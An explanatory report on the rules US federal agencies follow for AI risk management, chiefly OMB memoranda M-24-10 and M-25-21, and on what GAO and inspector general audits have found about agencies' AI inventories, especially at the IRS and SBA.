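# What government audits reveal about US federal agencies following their own AI risk management rules

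## What rules must US federal agencies follow when they use AI?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from transcribing meetings to helping diagnose patients. Since December 2020 they have had to list their AI uses, and since 2024 they have had to put safeguards on uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checks how fully agencies comply. So do inspectors general, independent auditors who each work inside a single agency.

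### How the rules came about

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020. It set common principles for the design, purchase and use of AI in government, and it first required agencies to inventory their AI uses. The same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 as part of a large spending bill. The Act requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies, to publish a memorandum on agency use of AI and keep it up to date. Agencies must publish plans for following the memorandum. In December 2022, Congress made the inventory a statutory requirement through the Advancing American AI Act, part of that year's defense authorization law.

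Putting the inventory into statute helped it survive when President Trump rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order, issued in October 2023, contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of federal AI requirements. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) cited the 2022 Act and Biden's order as the legal basis for the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cites the same Act, the older Executive Order 13960 and OMB's own current memorandum.

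The safeguards are less settled, because OMB sets their details by memorandum and each new memorandum can change them. OMB issued the first version, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies until December 1 of that year to apply minimum practices to any AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using it. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 then ordered a revision. On April 3, 2025, OMB, under a new director, rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. In the White House announcement (White House, 2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely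 because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

OMB has since added one memorandum on AI, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December 2025. It directed agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in new contracts for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and to update their procurement policies to match by March 11, 2026. Agencies must also ask vendors for some basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. M-26-04 did not change the safeguards in M-25-21, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for M-25-21 as of early July 2026. GAO reads the AI in Government Act as requiring the next update by April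 3, 2027.

### The terms agencies work with

M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defense law and adds some clarifications. The definition covers all machine learning, including generative AI and even the simplest models, but excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

Agencies report their AI by use case. M-25-21 uses this term throughout without defining it, but OMB's 2025 guidance defines it as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or provide the public with some benefit. Under this definition, one model used for two different jobs would count as two use cases.

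An AI use case inventory is an agency's list of its AI uses, which it must send to OMB and post in a public version at least once a year. The 2025 inventories covered uses in development, in pilot, in operation and recently retired, whether the agency built or bought the AI. OMB let agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, generating code and sorting email, because it considered listing every instance of ready-made commercial AI impractical. Agencies can't report high-impact uses this way. An agency that is unsure whether to list something should "err on the side of inclusion."

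The head of each agency must name a chief AI officer, who both promotes AI in the agency and oversees compliance with the rules on its risks. These duties can conflict. Overseeing compliance includes keeping the inventory and setting up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact. At the large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent and serve as vice-chair of an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary. Each agency must also publish either a plan for complying with the memorandum or a written statement that it does not use covered AI and does not expect to.

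Most of the weight in M-25-21 rests on the term high-impact AI. Vought defines it as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
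- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

A use stays in the category even if a human signs off at the end. It is removed if the output is found to be only a minor input, but the memorandum sets no threshold for how much weight makes a basis "principal."

OMB lists 15 purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact, including patient diagnosis, biometric identification by police, immigration risk assessments and eligibility for benefits. The presumption applies only to AI that is already a principal basis for an agency decision, and an official can rebut it by writing to the chief AI officer that the use does not meet the definition of high-impact. Agencies must publish a summary of each such determination. M-25-21 is inconsistent about whether OMB routinely receives the determinations. Under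 the body text, chief AI officers supply them on request, but under the closing table of actions, agencies report them every year.

An agency can waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular use of AI that it accepts is high-impact. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, in writing, after a risk assessment of that specific system. The officer can grant one on only two grounds: that applying the safeguard would leave people's safety or rights worse protected on the whole, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary of the reasons.

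### The seven minimum practices

High-impact AI triggers what OMB calls minimum risk management practices. In M-25-21 Vought sets out seven.

1. Pre-deployment testing. The agency tests the AI against the outcomes it expects in real use and plans how to reduce the risks. If the vendor keeps the code, model and data to itself, the agency has to test from outside, for instance by querying the service and observing what comes back.
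2. An AI impact assessment. Before deployment the agency writes down the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development looks for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk signs.
3. Ongoing monitoring. Staff keep testing and reviewing the AI once it is running, so as to catch faults, changes in the system or its data, and possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law.
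4. Training. The people who operate the AI learn, periodically and for that specific system, how to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. Human oversight. People supervise the AI and can intervene, to a degree that suits the use. Where practicable there is also a fail-safe that limits the harm if something goes wrong.
6. Remedies or appeals. Someone affected by a decision made with AI can get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate." The agency may adapt an appeals process it already has.
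7. Feedback. End users and the public have a way to comment on the use, where appropriate, and the agency takes those comments into account.

Some of these requirements are much stricter than others. The impact assessment produces a signed document, which an agency either has or lacks. Oversight only has to be "suitable," and the duties on appeals and feedback apply only where appropriate, so agencies and their auditors must judge for themselves what was suitable or appropriate in each case.

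If a high-impact use does not meet the practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." The only exceptions are waivers and pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no penalty for failing to discontinue a noncompliant use. Each agency judges and documents its own compliance, and must be ready to show OMB the documentation.

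### Deadlines

The periods in M-25-21 run from April 3, 2025. Whether agencies kept to them is a separate question.

| Action | Who must act | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | Every agency | 60 days | June 2, 2025 |
| Convene an AI governance board | Chief Financial Officers Act agencies | 90 days | July 2, 2025 |
| Publish an AI strategy | Chief Financial Officers Act agencies | 180 days | September 30, 2025 |
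| Publish a compliance plan | Every agency | 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | September 30, 2025 |
| Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | Every agency | 270 days | December 29, 2025 |
| Write a generative AI policy | Every agency | 270 days | December 29, 2025 |
| Put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI | Every agency outside the intelligence community | 365 days | April 3, 2026 |
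| Publish summaries of determinations and waivers | Every agency outside the intelligence community | 365 days | April 3, 2026 |
| Publish the use case inventory | Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community | Yearly | January 28, 2026, for the 2025 round |

### A benefits model, step by step

Suppose a department runs a housing benefit and buys a model, trained on past applications, that recommends which new applicants qualify. A caseworker sees each recommendation and makes the final decision.

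The model learned from data, so it is AI under the memorandum. A checklist program that applied the eligibility rules exactly as staff had coded them would not count as AI. Recommending who qualifies for the benefit is a use case, so the department has to list it even though a vendor built the model. The department cannot include it in the collective list of office tools.

Next, the department classifies the system. Access to the benefit is access to a government resource, and deciding requests for benefits is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes. The caseworker's signature doesn't change the classification if the caseworker mostly follows the model's recommendation. The department would have a better case for an exception if the model only sorted applications into a queue and the caseworker then judged each file independently. An official could make that argument in writing to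 the chief AI officer, and if it stood, none of the seven practices would apply. The classification therefore depends largely on how much caseworkers rely on the model, which is hard to see from outside the department.

If the department accepts that the use is high-impact, it might then test the model on old applications where it knows the right answer, sending the test cases to the vendor if it has no access to the model. It writes the impact assessment, has an uninvolved colleague review it and gets an official to accept the risk in writing. It trains caseworkers on this tool. After launch, staff watch for errors, especially when the eligibility rules or the mix of applicants change. A rejected applicant can use the department's ordinary appeals process, provided it leads to a timely review by a person.

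Agencies must also report on their AI use cases. For any use case, the OMB form can require them to state, among other things, whether the system has an authorization to operate (the formal security approval that a federal information system needs), whether the use involves personal information, and which demographic variables the model uses. For a high-impact use in full operation, they must answer nine more questions on risk management. Seven are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has completed an impact assessment and whether an appeal process exists. No field requires the assessment itself. The inventory therefore records what the agency says it has done, and someone else would have to examine the underlying documents to verify it.

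If the department was already using the model and had not finished this work by April 3, 2026, it had to stop using the model or get a waiver for whatever was missing.

### What the rules leave out

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, the computer systems used for intelligence, military command and similar functions. Other policies govern AI in these systems. The latest is a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the seven practices and the inventory, though OMB encourages them to adopt the practices.

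The Defense Department does not have to inventory individual AI use cases, but the minimum practices apply to its high-impact AI outside national security systems, as does the department's own responsible AI policy.

Basic and applied research is exempt too, unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency. OMB's inventory guidance narrowed this exemption by requiring agencies to also list research projects whose AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or which the agency has approved to move into operations. The memorandum also does not cover AI that an agency examines because the provider is the target of an enforcement action, or the rules agencies write for other people's AI. GAO, which does much of the auditing, falls outside the legal definition of an agency used here.

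An agency may keep a sensitive AI use out of its public inventory when disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but it must still report the use to OMB. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB expressly prohibits agencies from withholding an entry to prevent embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or violations of law.

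### What changed between 2024 and 2025

OMB kept much of M-24-10, some of it word for word. The chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and compliance plans stayed, as did the "principal basis" test, the two grounds for a waiver and the duty to stop using non-compliant AI. OMB merged the two earlier categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, into a single high-impact category and added an exemption for pilots. It gave agencies a year to comply; M-24-10 had given them about eight months, which OMB could extend by up to a year.

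The people subject to agency decisions lost the most when M-25-21 replaced the rules that Young issued. Under Young's rules, the department in the housing example would have had to notify applicants when use of the AI led to a denial, let them choose a human alternative where practicable, and check whether the model performed markedly worse for some demographic groups. M-25-21 includes none of these among its minimum practices. It still requires impact assessments to describe plans to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitoring to look for civil rights violations, but an agency can satisfy the minimum practices without comparing error rates between groups. Agencies also no longer have to seek out the views of affected communities and need only provide a way to send in feedback.

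Agencies can also keep a use out of the regulated category more easily than before. In 2024 the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. Only the chief AI officer could lift the presumption, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make the determination. OMB also dropped emotion detection, voting infrastructure and the detection of student cheating from the list, although an unlisted use still counts if it meets the definition. These changes make it hard to compare one year's inventory with the next. FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, said it was unclear how many of the old rights- and safety-impacting uses were also high-impact.

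Agencies are still working out which AI uses count as high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes pre-employment screening. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants, or quality control before an offer, likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

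## How do auditors check whether an agency follows the rules?

GAO and the inspectors general have the legal power to examine the records behind an agency's inventory, but they cannot order the agency to change anything.

### Who the auditors answer to

GAO answers to Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. GAO starts an evaluation when either house of Congress orders one, a committee with jurisdiction asks for one, or the comptroller general decides to do one.

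A federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their duties, activities and organization. In its protocols for dealing with agencies, GAO (2019) interprets this to include drafts, internal deliberations, classified files and companies' proprietary data. If an agency delays, the comptroller general can write to its head, who has 20 days to respond. The comptroller general can then report the refusal to the president, OMB, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress, and can sue after another 20 days.

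GAO cannot sue for records of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence activities, or for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The president or the OMB director can also block a suit by certifying that a record falls under certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations. Because OMB writes the AI rules, its director can in some cases stop GAO from suing for records about how agencies follow OMB's own rules.

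Inspectors general are in a more awkward position because each works inside the agency it audits. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for Congress, says they are meant to be independent and nonpartisan. They hire their own staff, have access to agency records and report directly to Congress. Federal law has established 70 such posts, according to the service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*. An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency head, who usually cannot stop an audit. The heads of a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, can stop one for national security or similar reasons.

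A GAO audit begins with a letter to the agency and an opening meeting. At the end, the agency generally gets between 7 and 30 days to comment on a draft report. If it disputes a finding, it has to supply any documents that support its version, and GAO states the disagreement in the published report. Because agencies can correct factual errors before publication, an uncontested finding is fairly strong evidence.

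After publication, the agency has 180 days to tell Congress and GAO in writing what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations. It doesn't have to agree with them. GAO keeps each recommendation open in a public database until the agency has carried it out or it is no longer relevant.

### What a finding consists of

GAO's *Requirements*, a portion of the Government Auditing Standards that federal auditors follow, lists four standard parts of an audit finding: criteria, condition, cause and effect. Auditors usually draw a recommendation from these parts.

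One of GAO's findings about the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how the parts fit together. GAO published it in December 2023, and Harris (2025) repeated it in *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to a House subcommittee.

| Part | Meaning | The VA finding |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The rule or standard that applies | OMB's instructions on what an AI inventory must contain |
| Condition | What the auditors found | VA's inventory left out some required information or gave it incorrectly |
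| Cause | Why the condition departs from the criterion | None given in the testimony |
| Effect | The actual or possible consequence | VA could be overseeing and managing its AI on the basis of faulty data |
| Recommendation | What the agency should do | Add the missing information and bring the data into line with the instructions |

VA had still not carried out the recommendation in September 2025, 21 months after GAO made it.

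A finding can leave out the cause and still meet the standards, which require auditors to develop only the parts of a finding needed to answer their audit question. If the question is how far agencies have got in meeting a legal requirement, the condition alone can be enough. But without a cause, the agency has less help in fixing the problem, and outsiders have little basis for deciding whether it was unwilling to comply, unable to comply or confused by the instructions.

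Harris describes a possible effect, and does not point to a VA decision that went wrong because of the inventory. Auditors may report potential effects, often with good reason, since waiting for harm would defeat the purpose of a safeguard. But a finding that an agency broke an AI rule does not by itself show that the AI hurt anyone.

### What auditors use as evidence

The standards sort evidence into three types: physical, documentary and testimonial. In an AI audit, physical evidence might come from watching staff use a system. Documentary evidence includes contracts, test results, impact assessments and the inventory data. Testimonial evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires. GAO adds a fourth type, analytical evidence, for its own calculations and comparisons.

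Evidence that auditors observe or compute themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable third party with no stake in the result is generally more reliable than evidence from the agency's management. This is a problem for AI audits, since much of the evidence comes from management. Agencies report their own AI inventories, and the officials who can explain an inventory are often the ones who compiled it. Auditors are supposed to find out what those officials did to make sure their information was reliable. They can then test the information directly, look for corroboration or, if neither is possible, report the limitation.

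Auditors also have to choose which systems to examine. Under GAO's standards, a statistical sample generally gives stronger evidence when auditors need a representative picture. When they don't, they may pick systems by judgment, for instance because those systems look risky. If an inspector general picks ten risky-looking systems out of 200 and finds that six have no impact assessment, the share of all 200 without one could still be far from 60% in either direction. Even a random sample will miss systems the agency never listed if auditors draw it from the agency's inventory.

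### Does the document exist, is it accurate, and does the safeguard work?

Much of the confusion about what an AI audit has established comes from treating these questions as one. For example, the department that uses a model to recommend who qualifies for a housing benefit states in its inventory that it has completed an impact assessment and that caseworkers oversee the model.

The easiest check is to ask the agency for the assessment and see whether it exists, covers the required topics and has the necessary signature. An auditor can do this without technical knowledge of the model, and it checks more than reading the inventory does.

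Checking whether the required assessment is accurate takes more work, because the auditor has to compare it with the system in use. The vendor may have replaced the model since the assessment was written. Or the assessment may describe caseworkers as judging every file independently, while case records show that they accept nearly all of the system's recommendations within seconds.

To test whether oversight works, the auditor would need to find cases where the model made a mistake and measure how often caseworkers caught it. This requires data on individual decisions, an independent way to determine the right answer, and staff who can do the analysis. It may also require the vendor's cooperation.

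A department may have an accurate assessment of a safeguard that fails in practice, or it may have no assessment but have caseworkers who reliably catch errors. The federal standards for internal control, the procedures an agency uses to make sure it meets its objectives, cover more than paperwork. Graduate School USA's *Establishing and Operating an Effective Internal Control System for Auditors* summarizes the 2025 edition as requiring the parts of the system to be effectively designed, implemented and operating. An auditor who has seen only a policy can assess its design to some extent but can tell very little about its operation.

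### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

OMB's rules set requirements for agencies but give auditors little guidance on how to check a machine learning system. GAO had published its AI Accountability Framework to provide such guidance in June 2021, almost three years before OMB's first memorandum on safeguards. According to GAO, the main difficulty is that auditors often cannot see how an AI system reaches its results, either because the software is inherently hard to understand or the vendor keeps it secret.

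GAO developed the framework from a two-day forum of government, industry, academic and nonprofit experts in September 2020, along with interviews and a review of the literature. It counted something as a key practice if at least two independent sources called it important. The result was 31 practices, each with questions for the auditor to ask and procedures for answering them. They fall into four areas:

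- Governance (nine practices) covers the organization and the particular system. Auditors look for clear goals, assigned responsibilities, staff with the right skills, a risk management plan specific to AI, and technical specifications. They also check legal compliance and whether outsiders can get information on how the system works.
- Data (eight practices) covers both the data used to build the model and the data it receives in operation. Auditors ask where the data came from, whether it is reliable and representative, why the developers chose particular variables, and how the agency protects security and privacy.
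- Performance (nine practices) covers each component and then the system as a whole. The agency should have defined its measures of success, tested against them, looked for bias and set procedures for human supervision.
- Monitoring (five practices) covers what happens after launch. The agency should decide in advance how much drift it will accept, meaning change over time in the data or in the model's behavior. It should record problems and corrections, reassess whether the system is still useful, and set conditions for expanding its use.

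One forum participant suggested checking whether an organization had named in advance the kinds of discrimination it was worried about. If it says it cares about gender discrimination but deliberately records nothing about gender, it cannot be testing for it. Others warned that some organizations avoid collecting such data because they fear legal liability, and that auditors should take this into account.

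Auditors can use GAO's framework as a criterion even though it is not law, because auditing standards allow benchmarks and good practice as well as legal requirements. But a finding based on the framework means something different from a finding based on M-25-21. An agency could satisfy all of OMB's current minimum practices and still fall short of the framework. For example, GAO's practices include involving a range of stakeholders throughout a system's life, whereas OMB no longer requires agencies to seek out the views of affected communities. Readers need to know which criterion the auditors used before they can judge how serious a finding is.

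Parts of the framework are also dated. GAO wrote it before federal agencies began using chatbots widely, and an agency that buys access to a commercial language model may have no way to document where the training data came from. GAO still uses the framework, and Harris recommended it to VA in 2025 in testimony largely about generative AI. Auditors have also applied it to working systems, and the results have varied a good deal by system.

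### The removal of inspectors general

In January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing one, and Trump gave neither. Eight of them sued, including the inspectors general of the Defense Department, VA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), all of which are major users of AI.

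In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the removals were unlawful. But she declined to reinstate the officials, partly because the president could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. The notice requirement still stands, but the ruling suggests that it gives inspectors general little practical protection from a president willing to ignore it.

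The effect on AI audits is hard to measure. The offices have career staff and kept working. HHS's office announced an audit of the department's AI governance in July 2026. VA's office was still inspecting health facilities that September, and was using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other inspection data, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). This is evidence against a general halt, but it can't rule out a subtler effect. For example, an acting inspector general might avoid subjects that could anger the White House, and there would be no report to show that an audit was never started.

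### What audits miss

Audit findings can become outdated because agencies' use of AI changes quickly. Harris testified in September 2025 that VA had reported 40 AI use cases in 2023 and 229 in 2024. The testimony still relied on those two inventories, although OMB had since replaced the memorandum in force when VA compiled the second one. An old finding can remain true, as VA's unfinished recommendation shows, but someone has to recheck it before treating it as current.

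Many agencies have also never had their AI audited, so a lack of bad findings about them is not evidence of good practice. Even HHS, which uses AI for purposes ranging from public health surveillance to fraud detection, was only at the start of an AI governance audit in mid-2026. The timeline in HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists only the announcement on July 2. The audit aims to determine whether HHS has established AI governance that meets federal and departmental requirements. Because it concerns the department's overall arrangements, it may reveal little about whether any particular tool works.

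The public record is least complete for sensitive uses of AI. Agencies can leave these uses out of their published inventories. GAO does not post reports containing classified or sensitive information on its website, though it generally lists their unclassified titles. The audited agency, not GAO, decides what is classified or sensitive. Auditors may therefore have examined police and security uses of AI more than the public can see, but this scrutiny may still be less than the risks warrant.

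Missing records are the hardest evidence to interpret. When an agency cannot produce test results, auditors can report that they found no documentation of testing, but staff may have tested the system without keeping a record. Either way, the agency has fallen short of M-25-21, which requires agencies to document their compliance. The difference still matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the system is safe, and auditors can often find that out only by testing the system themselves.

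## Do agencies know what AI they use?

Agencies only partly know what AI they use. GAO has found agencies that left AI uses off their inventories, added them months or years late, or described them wrongly. The rest of OMB's rules depend on these inventories, because an agency can't classify or safeguard a use that nobody has reported. Omissions are the hardest of these failures to detect, since an auditor who checks an inventory against its instructions sees only the uses it lists.

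### The baseline in 2023

In December 2023, GAO published a review of 23 agencies, all those covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act except the Defense Department. GAO compared the AI inventories that agencies had sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022 with instructions from the Chief Information Officers Council, an interagency body. The instructions required each entry to include the project's name, responsible office, contact, a short summary, its current stage, and whether to withhold the entry from the public.

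Twenty agencies listed 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. More than half came from NASA and the Department of Commerce. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported none. Agencies listed 516 of the uses as planned and 228 as in production. They gave no stage for another 346, more than a quarter of the total, so readers could not tell whether the AI was running.

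Five of the 20 agencies supplied comprehensive information about their AI uses: the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the National Science Foundation, and the Justice and Education Departments. The other 15 supplied information with gaps or errors. Together, the five had listed 19 uses, or 1.5% of the total. Education had one use to describe, while NASA had 390.

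| Problem | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | Included stage, responsible office, contact or whether to withhold the entry |
| Project stage not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 uses |
| Research uses that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 uses |
| Entries that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | State removed 15; Homeland Security also had some |
| Duplicate entries | 4 | Included eight with matching names and summaries |

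Some of these errors are minor. VA entered "FDA approved" as a project stage and argued that this was accurate and that none of the permitted answers fit. GAO replied that VA should have picked a permitted answer and explained it in the comments column. But VA persuaded the auditors to drop a different criticism by pointing out that the instructions allowed research projects that had led to a product. The research entries in the table are a bigger problem for anyone using the totals, since they make up 22% of all reported uses.

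GAO also checked whether agencies had met several broader requirements, such as publishing the inventory and naming an official responsible for AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met all that applied to them, 12 had met some, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt. Agencies most often lacked a full plan for updating the inventory and for fixing or retiring AI that didn't comply with the rules. Only ten of the 20 agencies with inventories had such a plan.

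The figure of ten fully compliant agencies is generous. GAO counted the inventory requirement as met if an inventory existed, even an inaccurate one, so the State Department got full credit despite its 15 entries that were not AI. SBA, also among the ten, had no inventory to prepare because it had reported no AI, which later turned out to be wrong.

White House offices were also behind. OMB had not issued the memorandum on agency use of AI that the AI in Government Act required by September 2021. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had not told agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI, and some did not know whether the requirement applied to them. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including 15 about correcting an inventory.

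This review could show that the entries were unreliable, but it did not involve a search for AI that agencies had failed to list.

### How GAO looked for missing entries at the IRS

GAO came closer to testing whether an inventory was complete in its March 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS is part of the Treasury Department and reports its AI uses publicly in Treasury's inventory, but it also keeps an internal one. In June 2025 the internal inventory listed 126 active uses, compared with the ten the IRS reported in August 2022. The 126 ranged from voice bots that answer taxpayers' questions to models that suggest which returns to audit, and the IRS listed 77 of them as still in development.

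The auditors first checked the entries for blank fields, possible duplicates and contradictory dates, and compared the offices named in entries with the technical documents they had for many of the uses. These checks can reveal faulty entries, but they can't find AI uses that have no entry.

The auditors looked for AI missing from the inventory by reviewing IRS documents, including some from GAO's other audits of the agency. When they found AI that did not seem to be listed, they interviewed the officials responsible for it in the IT office and in Criminal Investigation, the unit that investigates tax crimes. They also asked procurement officials how they would recognize AI in a contract.

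The omissions GAO found are well established, but there may be others, because GAO does not describe searching all of the IRS's contracts or software. We therefore cannot calculate what share of IRS AI is missing from the inventories. GAO did judge the inventories reliable enough to describe in general how the IRS uses AI.

### AI that agencies did not list

One missing use came from ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. GAO had noticed the omission in a separate June 2025 audit of identity checks. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The IRS has since started adding two entries for it.

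Criminal Investigation had also left out several contracted tools that gather information online to help build criminal cases. Its officials told GAO they planned to submit seven more uses. The auditors do not say whether any of these tools would count as high-impact. But OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement AI are high-impact, and the IRS could not properly determine whether these tools were if its AI governance staff had no record of them.

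SBA published nothing about its AI use for years. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) reports that SBA adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. The tool was publicly reportable, but SBA never reported it. Officials said they believed they had no AI to report for 2021 through 2023. GAO's draft of its 2023 review recorded SBA as having no AI, and SBA agreed that the draft was accurate.

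By 2024, SBA had an internal list of 21 AI uses at various stages. Its website said that a public inventory would follow by December 2024, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether SBA had sent the list to OMB. This failure differed from SBA's earlier one because the agency had identified at least some of its AI but did not disclose it to the public.

SBA then paused all its AI in March 2025 to review it against new executive orders and new leadership's priorities. Officials said that by then each of the 21 uses was paused or decommissioned, or had never gone into service. SBA published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, about six weeks after the deadline, listing seven uses, all started in 2025. OMB's instructions also cover AI retired within the past year, so some of the 21 may have belonged in the inventory too, but GAO does not determine whether any did.

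### AI that agencies listed late

IRS policy requires staff to add an AI use to the internal inventory as soon as managers commit resources to it. GAO found 43 uses that the IRS began before August 2022 but did not add until 2023 or later. Staff added another 27 several months after starting them, and 11 took one to two years or longer to appear.

Some of this is a start-up backlog. The IRS created its internal inventory only after it published its first list in August 2022, and the rules on what to include kept changing. That is a weaker excuse for the late listing of a tool that flags users of IRS systems who might be insider threats. Work on the tool began in November 2022, but it didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025, 31 months later.

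Late entries can also be a sign of improvement, because an agency that searches hard for forgotten AI will have more of them. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the IRS added ten existing uses that involved contractors, which GAO took as evidence that some of the people responsible had learned about the rules.

Delays in creating an inventory can still waste time and money. Two IRS units built separate tools to analyze the same tax form and find issues for audit. The unit that handles small businesses and the self-employed started its tool before there was an inventory to consult. Its officials said they might have avoided spending the time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner. GAO also found at least six AI uses across five units, from different vendors, that extracted data from paper tax forms. An inventory existed by then, but IRS policy did not require anyone to check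 it before starting a project.

### AI that agencies listed wrongly

In the June 2025 inventory, GAO found 62 entries with at least one quality problem. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit to the agency. Nearly 10% of entries lacked a status, such as active or paused, or a stage of development. At least 10% did not name all the units involved.

The form may partly explain the missing benefits. OMB's 2024 instructions asked for purpose and benefits in a single field, and IRS officials expect the separate field in the 2025 version to solve the problem. Some deployment dates in the IRS inventory were also wrong, which had more serious implications. In fall 2024, the IRS was using those dates to decide which AI uses to review first, ahead of an OMB deadline for AI oversight. The IRS corrected the dates in time after GAO pointed out the errors, but the errors could have left some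 AI unreviewed at the deadline.

The IRS and GAO also disagreed about what counts as a single use. The IRS had built a model to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units then adopted it to select returns for risk-based audits, and the IRS listed all three uses under one entry. The IRS defended this because the uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers, can carry different risks and may need its own decision on whether it is high-impact.

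GAO has the better argument. OMB bases its safeguards on how a model is used, and a model that is harmless in research can affect people when it helps choose whom to audit. The case is less clear for another combined entry, which covered a tool for translating old computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. The two operate independently, but the same developers use them in the same workflow, and OMB defines a use case as a "scenario," which could support the IRS's reading.

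All seven entries in SBA's first public inventory had operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that the projects were in early development and had no end users yet. A reader would have concluded that SBA was operating seven AI systems while SBA said its pause on AI was still in force.

### What the public can see

An agency's public AI inventory can be much shorter than its internal one, even when the internal one is complete. In December 2024, Treasury published 49 IRS uses of AI, while the IRS's internal inventory listed 107. Much of such a gap can be legitimate. Of the 126 uses in the internal inventory in June 2025, the IRS had marked 46 as sensitive, ten as exempt research and nine as both, leaving 61 that it could publish.

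Only 25 of those 61 appeared individually in Treasury's next inventory, in January 2026. IRS officials told GAO that some were missing because the staff responsible for them, or Treasury, had asked to withhold them. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold a system solely because the staff responsible for it ask. GAO generally did not assess the January 2026 inventory and gives no breakdown of the other 36. The IRS may have retired some of them, or Treasury may have moved some to the collective list of common commercial tools.

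GAO (2026) filled part of the gap by publishing a supplement to the audit with details of 57 active IRS uses of AI that were not sensitive, more than twice as many as appeared individually in Treasury's list.

### How agencies explain the gaps

Most of the officials responsible for the missing IRS entries said they had heard of the agency's AI governance process but did not realize it covered AI from contractors. GAO found this plausible. Under the IRS's 2025 policy, all unclassified AI belonged in the inventory, but the policy did not mention contractors or law enforcement. Neither did the agency's requests for entries or its internal presentations. Criminal Investigation officials also said that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools.

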